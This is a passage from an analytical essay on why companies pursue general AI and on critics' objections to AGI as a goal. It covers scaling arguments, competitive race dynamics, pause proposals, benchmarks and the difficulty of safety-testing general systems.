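It is less clear that the agent has to be as general as the definition makes it. The virtual biologist doesn't need to write extremely good novels, another ability on Amodei's list. It would need a wide knowledge of biology, chemistry, statistics and laboratory equipment, but that is much narrower than "most relevant fields". Amodei also expects general AI to help biology partly by helping to build more specialised tools like AlphaFold.

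### The bitter lesson

Rich Sutton, a computer scientist best known for work on machines that learn by trial and error, gave the standard argument for general methods in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). He looked back over seventy years of AI and found the same pattern several times. Researchers build their own knowledge of a subject into a program, which helps at first and which they enjoy. Then progress levels off, and a method that uses much more computation and much less human knowledge overtakes their program.

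In chess, the program that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search through possible moves, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to capture how people understand the game. Search also succeeded in Go about twenty years later, when programs combined it with learning from games against themselves. In a 1970s speech recognition competition, statistical methods beat programs with built-in knowledge of words and the human vocal tract. Neural networks likewise displaced hand-designed detectors of edges and shapes in computer vision. Sutton argues that because computing power keeps getting cheaper, methods that can use more of it will eventually beat methods that depend on how much their designers know, and that search and learning seem able to use it without limit.

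The examples in Sutton's "The Bitter Lesson" are good, but most of the machines in them were narrow. The lesson is about how to build a system for a given task, and it applies equally to an engineer who wants only a better detector of faulty components. Sutton ends by saying that AI agents should be able to discover as people can, but the history he cites doesn't show that they should all be one agent, or that the world needs them.

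To get from general methods to general models takes a further observation, which came from large language models. Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founding researchers, recalled that around 2011 he would hardly have known what to do with a computer ten times bigger. The paper on GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of 2020, then described a single system that got better at a large variety of practical tasks simply because its makers had trained a bigger one, in Karpathy's words as quoted by Willison (2024). That is a strong practical reason for making models broad. (Sutton himself has been sceptical that large language models are the right way to apply his lesson.)

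In "Three Observations", an essay of February 2025, Altman writes that a model's intelligence roughly equals the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it. Each equal gain in intelligence therefore requires multiplying the resources again. If ten times the spending buys one step, the next step costs a hundred times the original amount. Altman thinks this is worth paying because the economic value of each step grows even faster than the cost. The case for the spending depends entirely on that last claim, which the essay presents as an observation without supporting figures.

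### One model for people whom specialists never served

A specialised product needs a market. The tile importer needs help with her customs forms, but no software company is going to write a program for them, and she can't afford a lawyer for every shipment. Millions of other uses have already covered the cost of training a general model, so answering her questions costs very little. The same is true for someone with a rare disease or a tenant with an unusual clause in a lease.

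This argument assumes that training is the expensive part and each extra use is cheap, that a broad model is good enough at small, unusual tasks nobody has tested it on, and that its owner chooses to charge little. On price, Altman writes that the cost of using AI of a given level falls about tenfold every year, and that the price of a unit of text fell about 150-fold between GPT-4 in early 2023 and GPT-4o in mid-2024. When GPT-4o came out, he said a key part of OpenAI's mission was to put very capable tools in people's hands for free or at a low price. OpenAI had originally expected to create AI and use it to produce benefits for the world, but Altman now thought other people would use it to produce most of them.

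Amodei gives the example of people dealing with government offices, who are poorly served at present. A well-informed AI could help them claim everything they are legally entitled to and comply with rules they find confusing. He hopes that some technologies will spread in poor countries through ordinary markets, as mobile phones did in sub-Saharan Africa. But he guesses that only about half of the health benefits of AI would reach the poorest countries within five to ten years of powerful AI, and only after a huge effort. Altman also concedes that technology doesn't increase equality by itself. He has floated the idea of giving everyone on Earth a "compute budget", a personal allowance of AI to use as they like.

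This argument fits the chatbots people already use better than the others do. It supports building a general model but doesn't require an agent, since the importer can read the draft and send it herself. It also doesn't obviously require ever more capable models. If the price of a given level of AI falls tenfold a year, people need only wait for today's best model to come within almost everyone's reach. Developers could answer that the price falls partly because they keep developing more capable models, and that someone with a rare disease needs the best model rather than last year's.

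When Altman turns to agents, he imagines a thousand, or a million, AI systems working as junior software engineers, and then the same in every field of knowledge work. The first to benefit from a million cheap workers are the employers who would otherwise have hired people. The tile importer might gain too, as a very small employer, but the argument has moved from giving people access to expertise to replacing labour. Altman acknowledges that the balance of power between capital and labour "could easily get messed up".

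### "If one company does not build it, others will"

The argument about rivals is of a different kind, because even someone who wished that general AI had never been thought of could accept it. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Amodei called the idea of stopping or even substantially slowing the technology "fundamentally untenable". He wrote that the recipe for powerful AI is incredibly simple, little more than the right combination of data and computing power. He argued that if one company held back, others would get there nearly as fast, and that if every company in the democracies did, authoritarian countries would carry on, because the economic and military value is enormous and nobody has a way to enforce an agreement.

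In 2024 he had already proposed an alternative, an "entente" of democracies that would gain a clear lead in powerful AI, keep advanced chips from its adversaries, and offer a share of the benefits to countries that joined. In his June 2026 essay, he writes that a country three years behind in AI could be like an army of medieval swordsmen facing marines from the Second World War.

If the recipe is so simple, rivals should catch up quickly and being first should be worth little. Amodei answers that chips are hard to make, so democracies could gain a buffer of a few years by denying autocracies chips and the machines that make them. They could use that time to build more carefully while still staying ahead. This argument depends on export controls working, and on the leaders using their lead for caution instead of extending it. It gives a company no such buffer against rivals within democracies,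 where anyone can buy chips. Amodei wants common standards and regulation to handle that race.

The argument also works only if the builder is better than whoever would replace it. Each company can believe this about itself, and each new entrant gives the others another reason to hurry.

The position has changed since January. In June 2026 Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that Claude was writing more than 80% of the code the company merged, and warned that AI able to build its own successors could arrive before most institutions are ready. In a passage quoted in Constellation Research's *My internal monologue reading Anthropic's big idea posts*, the company said that effectively slowing the technology would "likely be a good thing" if it were possible. But it thought a slowdown could leave everyone less safe if it only let the least cautious developers catch up. Fortune (2026)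 reported that Anthropic would support a pause if several well-resourced laboratories at or near the frontier, in more than one country, agreed to stop under the same conditions.

In July more than 1,200 employees of leading laboratories signed "Pacing the Frontier", a statement asking the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development if that ever becomes necessary. The signatories include Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao (Fortune, 2026). In January Amodei had treated the lack of any means of enforcement as a reason to continue, but by the summer he was asking for somebody to create the means. The request shows that these signatories would like to be able to change the race, whether or not anyone can create those means.

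A race for power is mainly about agents, one of the three kinds of generality. The country of geniuses frightens a rival because it can design weapons and run cyber operations by itself. But this argument is only about who should have such agents first if they are coming anyway, so it is not a reason to want them in the world.

### The cost of waiting

The last argument is that the compressed century creates an obligation to build general AI. If general AI would cure diseases, then every year without it, people die whom the cures would have saved. Altman came close to saying this in "Abundant Intelligence", a September 2025 essay on building data centres. He wrote that with 10 gigawatts of computing power, AI could perhaps work out how to cure cancer, or could tutor every student on Earth. Nobody wants to choose between them, he wrote, "so let's go build". In August 2026, Hassabis announced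 that he would spend more time on Isomorphic Labs, his drug-discovery company. In his statement, quoted in *Cure all disease* (2026), he said that improving human health should be AI's number one application and that it is time for AI to "prove its unequivocal value to the world".

The moral premise is hard to dispute, since a death that a treatment could have prevented is just as bad when slow research delayed the treatment. The other three premises are harder to establish. First, the cures have to be real, which depends on every uncertain step in Amodei's reasoning. Second, the delay has to affect the systems that would find them. A pause on autonomous agents that run businesses would cause no deaths if work like AlphaFold's continued, but it would cause a great many if medicine needs the virtual biologist. Third, moving faster must not raise the chance of a disaster enough to cancel the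 gain.

Slow drug approval can delay new medicines just as slow AI can. Amodei thinks regulators arguably should have approved the COVID vaccines in about two months instead of nine. By the same reasoning, a seven-month delay in approval loses as many lives as a seven-month delay in AI, and a government could save those lives without any new model. In his 2026 proposals, Amodei wants faster approval for drugs that AI discovers, but for AI itself he wants compulsory testing by outsiders and a government power to block models that pose unacceptable risks in cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control or automated AI research.

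This is hard to reconcile with the pure argument from delay. Anyone who thinks an effective slowdown would probably be good has already judged that the extra time outweighs the lives that would be lost. Anthropic's leaders seem to hold that view, and they keep building mainly because they expect others to. Altman expresses no such reservation in his "let's go build" essay.

### Where the builders disagree

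Altman and Amodei both worry about AI in the hands of authoritarian governments, but they propose different responses. Altman wants to give individuals more power over the technology, including by releasing more of it openly, and to make superintelligence cheap, widespread and "not too concentrated with any person, company, or country". OpenAI's approach to safety has been to release systems gradually and learn from what happens. Amodei wants democracies to tightly control the supply of chips, and wants an agency modelled on the one that certifies American airliners to check the most capable models before release. In June 2026, Anthropic proposed a coordinated way to pause, a day after OpenAI had argued for a different approach, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

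They also differ over AI that improves AI. Altman wrote in 2025 that speeding up AI research is perhaps the most significant thing about advanced AI, and looked forward to a decade's worth of research in a year or even a month. Amodei expected in 2024 that the effect would be smaller than people imagine, because other factors would limit progress. In 2026 Anthropic said that AI that improves AI could do enormous good in science and health care but might also make it harder for people to keep control.

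Microsoft has gone further than either in its September 2026 draft code of conduct for its own models, which ranks human control above capability. A company that applied this ranking strictly could still offer the importer her chatbot and the biologist a better AlphaFold. It would have more trouble providing the country of geniuses, whose value in Amodei's argument comes from how much it can do without waiting for a person to approve the next step.

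## The criticism that AGI is too vague to be a sound goal

The leading builders want somewhat different machines, and they don't agree on whether to call them AGI. In 2025, Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues, sixteen researchers in all from universities, companies and non-profits, treated that disagreement as a serious problem. In their paper against AGI as a "north-star goal", which includes the list of nineteen definitions, they argue that researchers choose their goals badly when they organise them around a term this contested. They do not argue that AGI is impossible or that it would be dangerous.

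Blili-Hamelin and colleagues describe six "traps", or obstacles to setting worthwhile goals. Researchers can fall into any of them without mentioning AGI, but Blili-Hamelin and colleagues think that talk of AGI makes them all worse.

### How a vague goal misleads

People who use the same word tend to assume that they share an aim, which the paper calls the illusion of consensus. For example, OpenAI's charter defines AGI without mentioning profits, but according to press reports from December 2024, OpenAI and Microsoft had agreed the year before that OpenAI would achieve AGI only when its systems could generate at least $100 billion in profits. Someone who heard that OpenAI was close to AGI might picture a machine that could run a laboratory, while the two companies could mean a system that could earn that much money. Disagreements about what privacy and fairness mean, by contrast, are useful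 because everyone knows about them.

A vague goal also encourages bad science, because a claim is hard to refute when nobody knows exactly what it means. In 2022, researchers built a model that could link specific objects to their wider visual context, and offered this as evidence of "imagination". To support that claim, they would have needed to show that the model's ability is related to what people do when they imagine things. Talk of AGI encourages such unsupported claims, since almost any new ability can count as a step towards a goal that nobody has specified.

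Another trap is to present a choice about values as a technical matter. In 2007, Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter defined universal intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. This seemingly neutral definition allows a system to score highly while pursuing any goal, however pointless. Someone who thinks that intelligence includes recognising pointless goals would want a different measure and would probably want to build a different system.

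Goals can also win through luck or money, which Blili-Hamelin and colleagues call the goal lottery. Researchers neglected neural networks for decades, for reasons that turned out to be poor, and the method revived in the 2010s partly because chips that suited it had become widely available. The paper puts OpenAI's economic definition of AGI in the same category. A company has an obvious incentive to aim at paid work, but the incentive is not an argument that AI research should aim there. (The history of neural networks should make critics a little careful too, since the approach that luck eventually favoured was also the one that worked.)

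The last of these five traps is excluding people from the choice of goals. In 2015, image-recognition software labelled Black people as gorillas, and the problem persisted more than eight years later. A project that promises to serve everyone especially needs to hear from the people its products fail. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues say that academic disciplines are excluded too. Companies say they are building something like human intelligence, often without paying much attention to what psychologists have learned from generations of debate about it.

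### Generality debt

The sixth trap, generality debt, bears most directly on whether anyone has asked what general AI is for. The name comes from technical debt, which programmers incur when they write hasty code to meet a deadline and then spend far longer repairing it. Generality debt builds up when a tool's makers rely on its breadth to put off deciding what it is for. Someone still has to decide eventually, and by then it takes more work.

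Before a company can sell translation software to a tile importer, it has to choose the languages, decide whether the product should handle contracts as well as invoices, and set an acceptable error rate. To set that rate, it has to know that a wrong quantity on an invoice matters more than a clumsy phrase. The maker of a chatbot can skip these decisions. When the importer asks the chatbot to explain a customs form, perhaps nobody has decided whether it is suitable for customs advice or how many errors are acceptable. She makes that decision herself by relying on the answer, and she may not find out that it was wrong until the port holds her shipment.

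The vagueness is also a scientific problem. Most papers that depend on the idea of generality never define it, though it can mean different things in practice. A hospital whose patients differ from those in the training data needs a model that copes with unfamiliar cases, whereas an employer who wants to replace an office needs one that performs many different tasks. A developer can announce a "more general" model without saying which of these abilities has improved. Benchmarks described as "holistic" have a similar weakness. They are usually collections of specific tests, and even if each test measures its own task properly, the collection may not match what users need.

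Postponing a decision can be wise, though. Altman came to expect most of AI's benefits to come from its users, and no committee would have planned one product both to explain a rash and to complain about broken tiles. "Debt" is a fair word here, since companies often borrow for good reasons. But a borrower normally knows how much it owes and repays the money itself. With a general model, the developer collects the revenue, while hospitals, schools and importers each have to work out what the model is good for. The criticism is strongest when it is about who does this work.

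### Three recommendations

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues want researchers to state their scientific, engineering and social goals in highly specific terms, so that others can judge whether they are worth pursuing. "Find breast tumours a year earlier" would qualify, unlike "advance towards AGI". They also want the field to pursue many goals by many methods, with computing power spread more evenly among them instead of going mostly to one. And they want more people to help choose the goals, including users, experts from other fields, people affected by the results and the workers who label the data.

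They consider keeping AGI as a goal but defining it better. They accept that careful definitions help, and they can't rule out a good one. But they think AGI often attracts people because it offers the whole field a single vision, which conflicts with having many goals. They also think the word is now so hyped that no definition will contain the hype, and that researchers who pursue AGI lose sight of what people need.

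If the field must have one overall goal, the critics suggest supporting and benefiting human beings. This is at least as vague as AGI, and OpenAI already says that AGI should benefit all of humanity. The suggestion is better than it looks, because researchers have established ways to test whether a product helps particular patients or customers. But they can use these methods only after somebody has specified which patients or customers the product should help, so most of the suggestion's value comes from the recommendation to be specific.

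### What a definition leaves out

In *Unsocial Intelligence*, Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart argue that every definition of AGI involves values because intelligence is a "thick" concept, one that both describes and evaluates, as "health" does. To call behaviour intelligent is partly to approve of it, so people with different values will disagree about which behaviour counts as intelligent.

Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak proposed that a machine should be able to enter an average American home and make a cup of coffee. A laboratory with this goal would spend its money on robots that can find the cups in a stranger's kitchen, and its work might one day help someone who can't get out of bed. A laboratory that followed OpenAI's charter would look first at paid jobs. Most definitions compare one machine with one person, but Bostrom also considers the combined ability of all humanity. A field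 that modeled intelligence on groups might build very different systems.

The best-known attempt to make the term more precise is "levels of AGI", a scheme by Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind that grades systems on performance and generality. Performance runs from no AI at Level 0 to superhuman at Level 5. According to *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025), a "Competent" general system performs at the 50th percentile of skilled adults across most tasks, an "Expert" one at the 90th and a "Virtuoso" at the 99th. The chatbots of about 2024 reached only the lowest general level, "Emerging AGI".

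This is an improvement because two people can agree that a system performs at the 50th percentile even if they disagree about whether it is AGI. Autonomy has its own scale, so a system doesn't have to act alone to reach a high level. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues say Morris's group arguably escapes the illusion of consensus.

The phrase "most tasks" is harder to make precise. Suppose a system performs at the 90th percentile on 600 of 1,000 tasks and fails the other 400. It counts as an expert if "most" means more than half, but not if it means four fifths. And if the 400 failures all involve arranging meetings, a tester could reasonably count them as a single task, making the system an expert at 600 tasks out of 601. Whether the system qualifies therefore also depends on a value judgement about which tasks matter enough to count separately.

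According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel also object that the scheme treats systems as either narrow or general, and they propose five degrees of breadth instead. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that there is no settled procedure for changing the levels, and that the choice of tests remains tied to the laboratory that wrote the scheme. *Unsocial Intelligence* compares the scheme with the car industry's levels of driving automation that inspired it. Those levels were supposed to simplify communication, but critics say they also made full automation look like the natural future of transport. A scale of AGI levels could have the same effect, because people tend to assume that everyone should aim for the top level.

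### Whether a test can measure general ability

Researchers used to cite benchmarks, standard sets of questions for comparing models, as evidence of progress towards general AI. In *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021) argued that no benchmark could provide such evidence. Their title comes from a Sesame Street book in which Grover visits a museum that claims to contain everything in the world. He finds rooms for carrots and for things that can tickle you, but the door marked "Everything Else" leads outside.

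Their main examples were ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and GLUE, a set of tests of language understanding. In ImageNet, 45% of the photographs came from the United States and about 1% each from China and India. GLUE's creators asked colleagues informally for ideas, received about 30 and kept eight or nine, partly for practical reasons such as licensing. All the tasks were in English, and most involved classifying single sentences or pairs of sentences. In January 2021 a Microsoft model called DeBERTa, which could classify sentences but not hold a conversation, beat the human score on GLUE's successor. Microsoft nevertheless called it "an important milestone toward general AI".

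Averages can also mislead. Raji and colleagues quote the computer scientist Kiri Wagstaff, who observed that 80% accuracy might satisfy a botanist sorting irises but not someone deciding which mushrooms to eat.

The strongest reading of the argument is that nobody can draw a fair sample of all tasks, because nobody has defined the full set. A driving examiner doesn't need to see a learner on every road, but only because the examiner knows roughly which roads there are. This reading doesn't rule out testing for particular abilities.

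Later evidence suggests that one test can reveal more than the argument implied. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) collected the scores of 39 models on 14 benchmarks between 2019 and 2025. Among 19 models with results on the same five tests, one underlying factor accounted for 90% of the variation in scores, compared with 40–60% in people. A model that was good at mathematics was usually good at programming and general knowledge too, so a few tests could predict performance on others.

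The pattern may be weakening. On a set of four tests, the factor's share fell from 92% in 2023 and early 2024 to 64% after September 2024, when models specialised in reasoning arrived. The 64% figure is based on only four models, and Krakauer treats it as provisional. Some of the correlation also exists because later models are better at everything and because companies train their models with well-known benchmarks in mind.

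Benchmarks have changed a lot since 2021. Researchers now replace new tests within months because leading models approach the maximum score so quickly, and some newer tests involve fixing real software bugs instead of labelling sentences. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), then all at Google DeepMind, start from ten mental faculties studied by psychologists, such as memory, attention and social cognition. They want private questions that models can't have seen in training, outside auditors, and comparisons with a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school. Their approach answers much of the complaint that test-makers chose their tasks arbitrarily.

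But Burnell and colleagues think that existing benchmarks can't yet measure these faculties reliably. They add that even good benchmarks can't replace trials in the setting where people will use a system, and they call such trials "absolutely critical". So researchers at a laboratory that wants to build AGI share the critics' view that a high general score doesn't show that a system is fit for a particular job.

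### Can anyone test a system that is meant for everything?

The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile P. Torres took the argument from measurement to safety in 2024. Their paper is best known for tracing the pursuit of AGI to a group of ideologies, but its engineering argument doesn't depend on that history. In outline, Gebru and Torres reason as follows:

1. To test whether a system is safe, engineers need to know its standard operating conditions: what it is for, who will use it and in what circumstances.
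2. A system that is meant to do anything in any environment has no standard operating conditions.
3. Engineers therefore cannot design tests to establish what people should and should not use it for.
4. Researchers should therefore work on defined tasks, for which they can develop safety protocols.

The first premise is standard engineering practice. Singapore AISI's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026), a document on AI safety, follows the same order of defining the system's purpose, building it, and then checking that it works as specified.

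A tumour detector is an example of what the premise requires. Suppose its makers intend it to read breast scans from two types of scanner, for women aged 50 to 70, and to mark suspicious areas for a radiologist. A hospital can test it on 10,000 old scans whose outcomes doctors know. If 60 of the women had cancer and the detector marks 54 of them, it misses one in ten. If it also marks 500 of the healthy women, the false alarm rate is about 5%. The hospital can compare both figures with its radiologists' record. It also knows when the figures stop applying, such as when it buys a new scanner or starts screening women of 35.

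To do the same, the makers of a general assistant would need a representative sample of everything people will ask it, together with the right answers. Some requests have no right answer, and many will come from people in circumstances nobody foresaw. A radiologist might ask for a second opinion on a scan, while a frightened woman might upload a photograph of the same scan and ask whether to cancel her holiday. An answer that is useful to the radiologist could harm the woman.

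But the hospital can still run the general assistant on the same 10,000 scans, despite its breadth. If the assistant also misses six tumours in 60, the hospital has learned as much about it as about the detector, at least for that job. Nobody can test the assistant for every job in advance. The conclusion that such systems "cannot be appropriately tested for safety", quoted from the abstract on the Center for Genetics and Society's website, therefore holds for the system as a whole but not for its individual uses.

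Jaiswal (2025), in a summary titled *The TESCREAL Bundle*, quotes the stronger claim that today's systems are "unscoped and thus unsafe". That goes too far, because a system without a defined scope may be safe in a given use even if nobody has shown that it is. Narrow systems also differ only in degree. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) hold in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* that testing alone is not enough to assure any computer system that poses serious risks. Testing on 10,000 scans, for example, would probably miss a fault that appears once in a million.

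General-purpose computers are the best precedent for the builders of AGI. In the 1960s, people evaluated new machines without trying every program the owner might run. Raji and colleagues recount that from 1962 buyers could consult reports comparing computers on a few typical tasks, and that by 1976 the US government was using mock programs to help it choose what to buy. The manufacturer could check that the machine carried out each basic instruction correctly, because a manual specified what each one did. The customer then tested the payroll program, which had a particular purpose, so it didn't matter that the machine had none.

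A language model fits this precedent only in part. No manual specifies the correct response to each request, and the same model can give very different results when it repeats a complex task. In a chatbot, the closest equivalent to the payroll program is a sentence that the user has just typed. A company that builds a customs-advice service on a general model can define the task and test it, much as the computer's customer did, but an importer who asks the chatbot directly doesn't have the protection of that testing.

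Developers have another answer, which is to test for a short list of dangerous abilities instead of every use, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or break into a power company's network. The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, was already working on a standard for such tests in 2023, according to GovAI. These tests make sense because a catastrophe can matter more than a thousand small errors, and testers don't need to know what most users want. But a model that fails to do something dangerous in one test might succeed when someone asks differently or gives it better tools. The list also leaves out ordinary harms, such as a misread scan.

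The argument from operating conditions is hardest to answer when the general system is an agent. A hospital decides what to use a chatbot for, but an agent told to make a firm profitable chooses its own tasks, so neither the developer nor the owner can list them beforehand. One response is to restrict the agent's access. Singapore AISI's first principle for managing agents is "least privilege", which means giving a program only the access its job requires. This is sensible, but someone must first define the job, and an agent made safer in this way is less general in practice.

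### Has AGI already arrived?

In February 2026, four academics claimed in *Nature* that AGI already exists. In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) started from an informal definition of general intelligence as "a system that can do almost all cognitive tasks that a human can do". They accepted that any exact threshold is arbitrary. They mainly argued that people should judge machines as they judge one another, by what they say and do, without demanding perfection or a human-like brain.

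Chen and colleagues assessed the evidence in three tiers, according to Johnson's article for their university. The lowest requires ordinary conversation, and in a 2025 study judges took the language model GPT-4.5 for a human 73% of the time. The next requires expert work, such as gold-medal performance in olympiads and doctoral-level problem solving in several fields. The highest requires revolutionary scientific discoveries, which very few people ever make. Chen and colleagues concluded that language models had already met the first two tiers and that this was enough to count as general intelligence.

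In the comments on *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, a post on the philosophy website Daily Nous, Daniel Story observed that the definition of general intelligence started from what humans can do, but then excluded controlling a body as a human-centred bias. The philosopher Tim Maudlin objected that behaviour alone can't show whether a system is intelligent. An enormous table listing a good reply to every possible message would produce the same conversation as an intelligent system, without having any intelligence.

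Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus replied in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated* that Chen and colleagues had lowered the standard. They argued that AGI originally meant reliable performance in unfamiliar situations and the ability to pursue goals independently. They discounted AI's successes on open mathematical problems partly because some of the problems were obscure. AI has since solved famous ones, but this doesn't affect their point about definitions. Chen and colleagues say in *Nature* that intelligence doesn't require autonomy, while OpenAI's charter includes autonomy in its definition of AGI, so the same chatbot could be AGI under the first definition but not the second.

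The existence of very broad systems makes one version of the criticism implausible, namely that a field needs an agreed definition of AGI to make rapid progress in that general direction. Engineers made that progress without using one, by training models to predict text, which is a precise task, and then improving them on many other tasks that they could score. Defenders of the goal could add that a north star only has to indicate a direction, and that medicine has done well with the vague goal of health.

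Medicine, however, has specific goals as well as a vague one, and patients can usually tell whether they feel better. The criticism is strongest as a point about what the word AGI can justify. If Chen and colleagues are right, the builders reached their goal some time ago and now need another reason to continue. If Marcus and his co-authors are right, the builders still have some way to go, though the two sides disagree about what would count as AGI. In either case, a company can't defend the next model just by saying that it brings AGI closer. It has to name something people want that the model will do, as Amodei does when he describes the virtual biologist, and other people can then ask whether that job needs a general system.

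## The criticism that the goal serves its builders' interests and beliefs

Critics who consider AGI a poor research goal give two main explanations for why so many capable people pursue it. The first is that the builders benefit, because the promise of AGI attracts capital, makes heavy losses look like investment and helps them win government support. The second is that they believe in it, since several people who founded or first funded the laboratories were close to movements that expect AGI to transform human life or end it. Neither explanation shows that AGI is undesirable, because people can want a good thing for bad reasons. But both affect how far to trust the builders' own account, and they call for different remedies.

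### What the promise is worth to a company

In a 2025 chapter on what it calls AGI mythology, the AI Now Institute argued that the goal of AGI serves its builders' interests. A promise of better hearing aids justifies spending about as much as they are worth, but AGI is meant to solve problems that have defeated everyone else, so there is no obvious limit to what people might spend or damage to get it. The institute's example is Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, who argued that people are not organised to solve climate change anyway and that AI has the best chance of doing so. By this reasoning, worsening climate change strengthens the case for building data centres, even though they contribute to it.

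The promise of AGI also sustains investment in ever larger models, which only a few companies can afford to train, and those companies would gain most if AGI arrived. People have been predicting human-level AI within a couple of decades since the middle of the last century. In *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, James O'Sullivan, who teaches digital humanities in Cork, argues that such a date is close enough to justify investing now but too distant for anyone to have to answer for the forecast. He adds that private investors will keep the gains if the technology succeeds, while the public will bear the sunk costs if it fails. This is only partly right, because companies and their shareholders have paid for most of the data centres and would lose first. The public could still be left with power lines and industrial policies designed for an industry that had shrunk.

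The sociologist Alex Hanna and the linguist Emily Bender argue in *The Myth of AGI* (2025) that governments use the promise of AGI as a cover for abandoning the social contract. If AI will soon fix homelessness, as California's governor has suggested it can, a state has less reason to build houses. If AI will "crash wages" but make goods almost free, as the investor Marc Andreessen expects, protecting wages looks pointless. Hanna and Bender also say that such promises lay behind Stargate, the data-centre project that Sam Altman and others announced at the White House in January 2025, and behind a ten-year ban on state AI laws, which the industry wanted and the House of Representatives passed that spring. The Senate removed the ban by 99 votes to 1.

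AI companies can also profit from warnings of disaster. In *Views on AI aren't binary*, Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024) explain that talk of human extinction makes a company's product sound powerful, which attracts recruits and investors. It can also lead regulators towards expensive rules that only large companies can follow, and away from complaints about copyright or low pay. The warnings could still be true even though companies benefit from them.

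Some of the argument is out of date. In 2025 the AI Now Institute cited a survey of nearly 500 AI researchers, 76% of whom thought that scaling up existing methods was unlikely to produce AGI, and it described the models of the time as shallow. AI has since solved famous problems in mathematics, and customers pay Anthropic billions of dollars a quarter, so it is much harder to call the promise of AGI empty. The parts of the argument about who gains from that promise still apply, because a promise can serve the people who make it even if it is true.

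Government officials can also make such promises, and believe them, without a frontier developer persuading them. In the 1980s the Reagan administration spent about $1 billion on the Strategic Computing Initiative, which sought broad advances in AI. The government hoped for new military abilities and feared that Japan would get ahead. The AI Now Institute regards the programme as a failure and a warning.

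### The $100 billion clause

Critics often cite OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft as proof that AGI is really about money. Hanna and Bender point out that the agreement's profit threshold is much better defined than the public descriptions of AGI. The history of the AGI clause is more complicated. In *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, Willison (2026) reconstructs it from the companies' statements and press reports.

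When Microsoft first invested in OpenAI in 2019, OpenAI said it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" to Microsoft. Microsoft's commercial rights would end if OpenAI achieved AGI. This condition makes more sense if OpenAI's leaders thought AGI was possible and too important for an investor to own. A company that cared only about money would have had little reason to keep its most valuable future product from its richest partner.

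The condition also gave both companies a stake in how AGI was defined. OpenAI could escape its obligations by declaring that it had built AGI, and in 2023 the $100 billion profit threshold protected Microsoft against an early declaration. The figure was roughly the maximum profit that OpenAI's earliest investors, including Microsoft, were entitled to receive, according to The Information. Microsoft would therefore keep its rights at least until OpenAI could pay those investors in full. That could have taken many years, since OpenAI did not expect its first annual profit until 2029, according to The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns*.

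The figure reflects how Microsoft protected its investment more than what anyone at OpenAI thought intelligence was. The definition in OpenAI's charter, which doesn't mention profit, stayed the same throughout. In October 2025 the companies agreed that a panel of independent experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI. In April 2026 they changed the terms so that what OpenAI owes Microsoft no longer depends on whether it has reached AGI (Quartz, 2026). According to Microsoft (2026), OpenAI will pay it a share of revenue until 2030, up to a cap and "independent of OpenAI’s technology progress", and Microsoft's licence will run until 2032. Quartz (2026) reported that the share is 20%.

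Over seven years, a condition that kept an investor from getting AGI turned into a measure of investors' returns and then disappeared in a deal that Microsoft presented as a source of certainty. OpenAI's goal did not come from commercial pressure, but when money depended on what the goal meant, the investors' lawyers had a large say in defining it.

In Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, each side accused the other of acting for gain, as Bloomberg Government's *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI* recounts. The jury "sidestepped" the question of motive, in the words of Michigan Public (2026), by finding that Musk had sued too late. But the trial did show that Musk and Altman had agreed they needed enormous amounts of money, according to O'Brien (2026), in *Could anything but profit steer AI?*. Both believed in AGI and expected it to be extremely expensive, and that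 expectation gave investors their influence.

### Two essays, four rhetorical moves

Barkett looks for the builders' interests in how they write. He uses the idea of a sociotechnical imaginary. This is a vision of a desirable future, reached through technology, that institutions back and perform in public. Sheila Jasanoff and Sang-Hyun Kim developed the idea to study governments, such as South Korea's when it promoted nuclear energy. Barkett applies it to companies, which can shape the public's picture of the future in the same way but have no formal duty to answer to the public for it.

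Barkett closely reads two essays from the autumn of 2024, Altman's "The Intelligence Age" and Dario Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace*, for what their wording makes seem natural, what they leave out and whom they present as an authority. The essays suit a comparison because they come from competing companies and differ greatly in style. Altman writes briefly and expresses few doubts, while Amodei's essay is about ten times as long and has many qualifications. Barkett still finds the same four moves in both.

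Barkett uses the term "self-exemption" for when a writer rejects the role of prophet and then takes it. Amodei says he dislikes it when AI leaders talk "like a prophet leading their people to salvation", then predicts cures for most diseases and a doubled human lifespan. Another move, teleological naturalization, presents AGI as the next stage of history rather than something particular companies decided to build. Altman, for example, describes a progression from the Stone Age through farming and industry to the Intelligence Age, as if it were inevitable.

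A writer can also admit a problem and immediately present it as part of the good news, which Barkett calls qualified acknowledgment. Altman accepts that AI will change people's jobs but says that nobody today wishes they were a lamplighter. The last technique, implicit indispensability, makes a company seem necessary without presenting it as a business. Amodei names Anthropic only twice, and neither essay mentions revenue, investors or competitors.

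Barkett is persuasive about the sense of inevitability in Altman's essay. Altman writes that "deep learning worked", which presents the result as if nobody had chosen to fund the work. The claim that the admissions of difficulty don't affect the argument is less fair to Amodei. He predicts that discovery will speed up tenfold instead of a hundredfold because of the limits he lists, and he makes no confident promise about democracy. The charge of implicit indispensability is also hard to disprove, because Amodei is criticized for barely mentioning Anthropic but would have been accused of advertising if he had praised it often.

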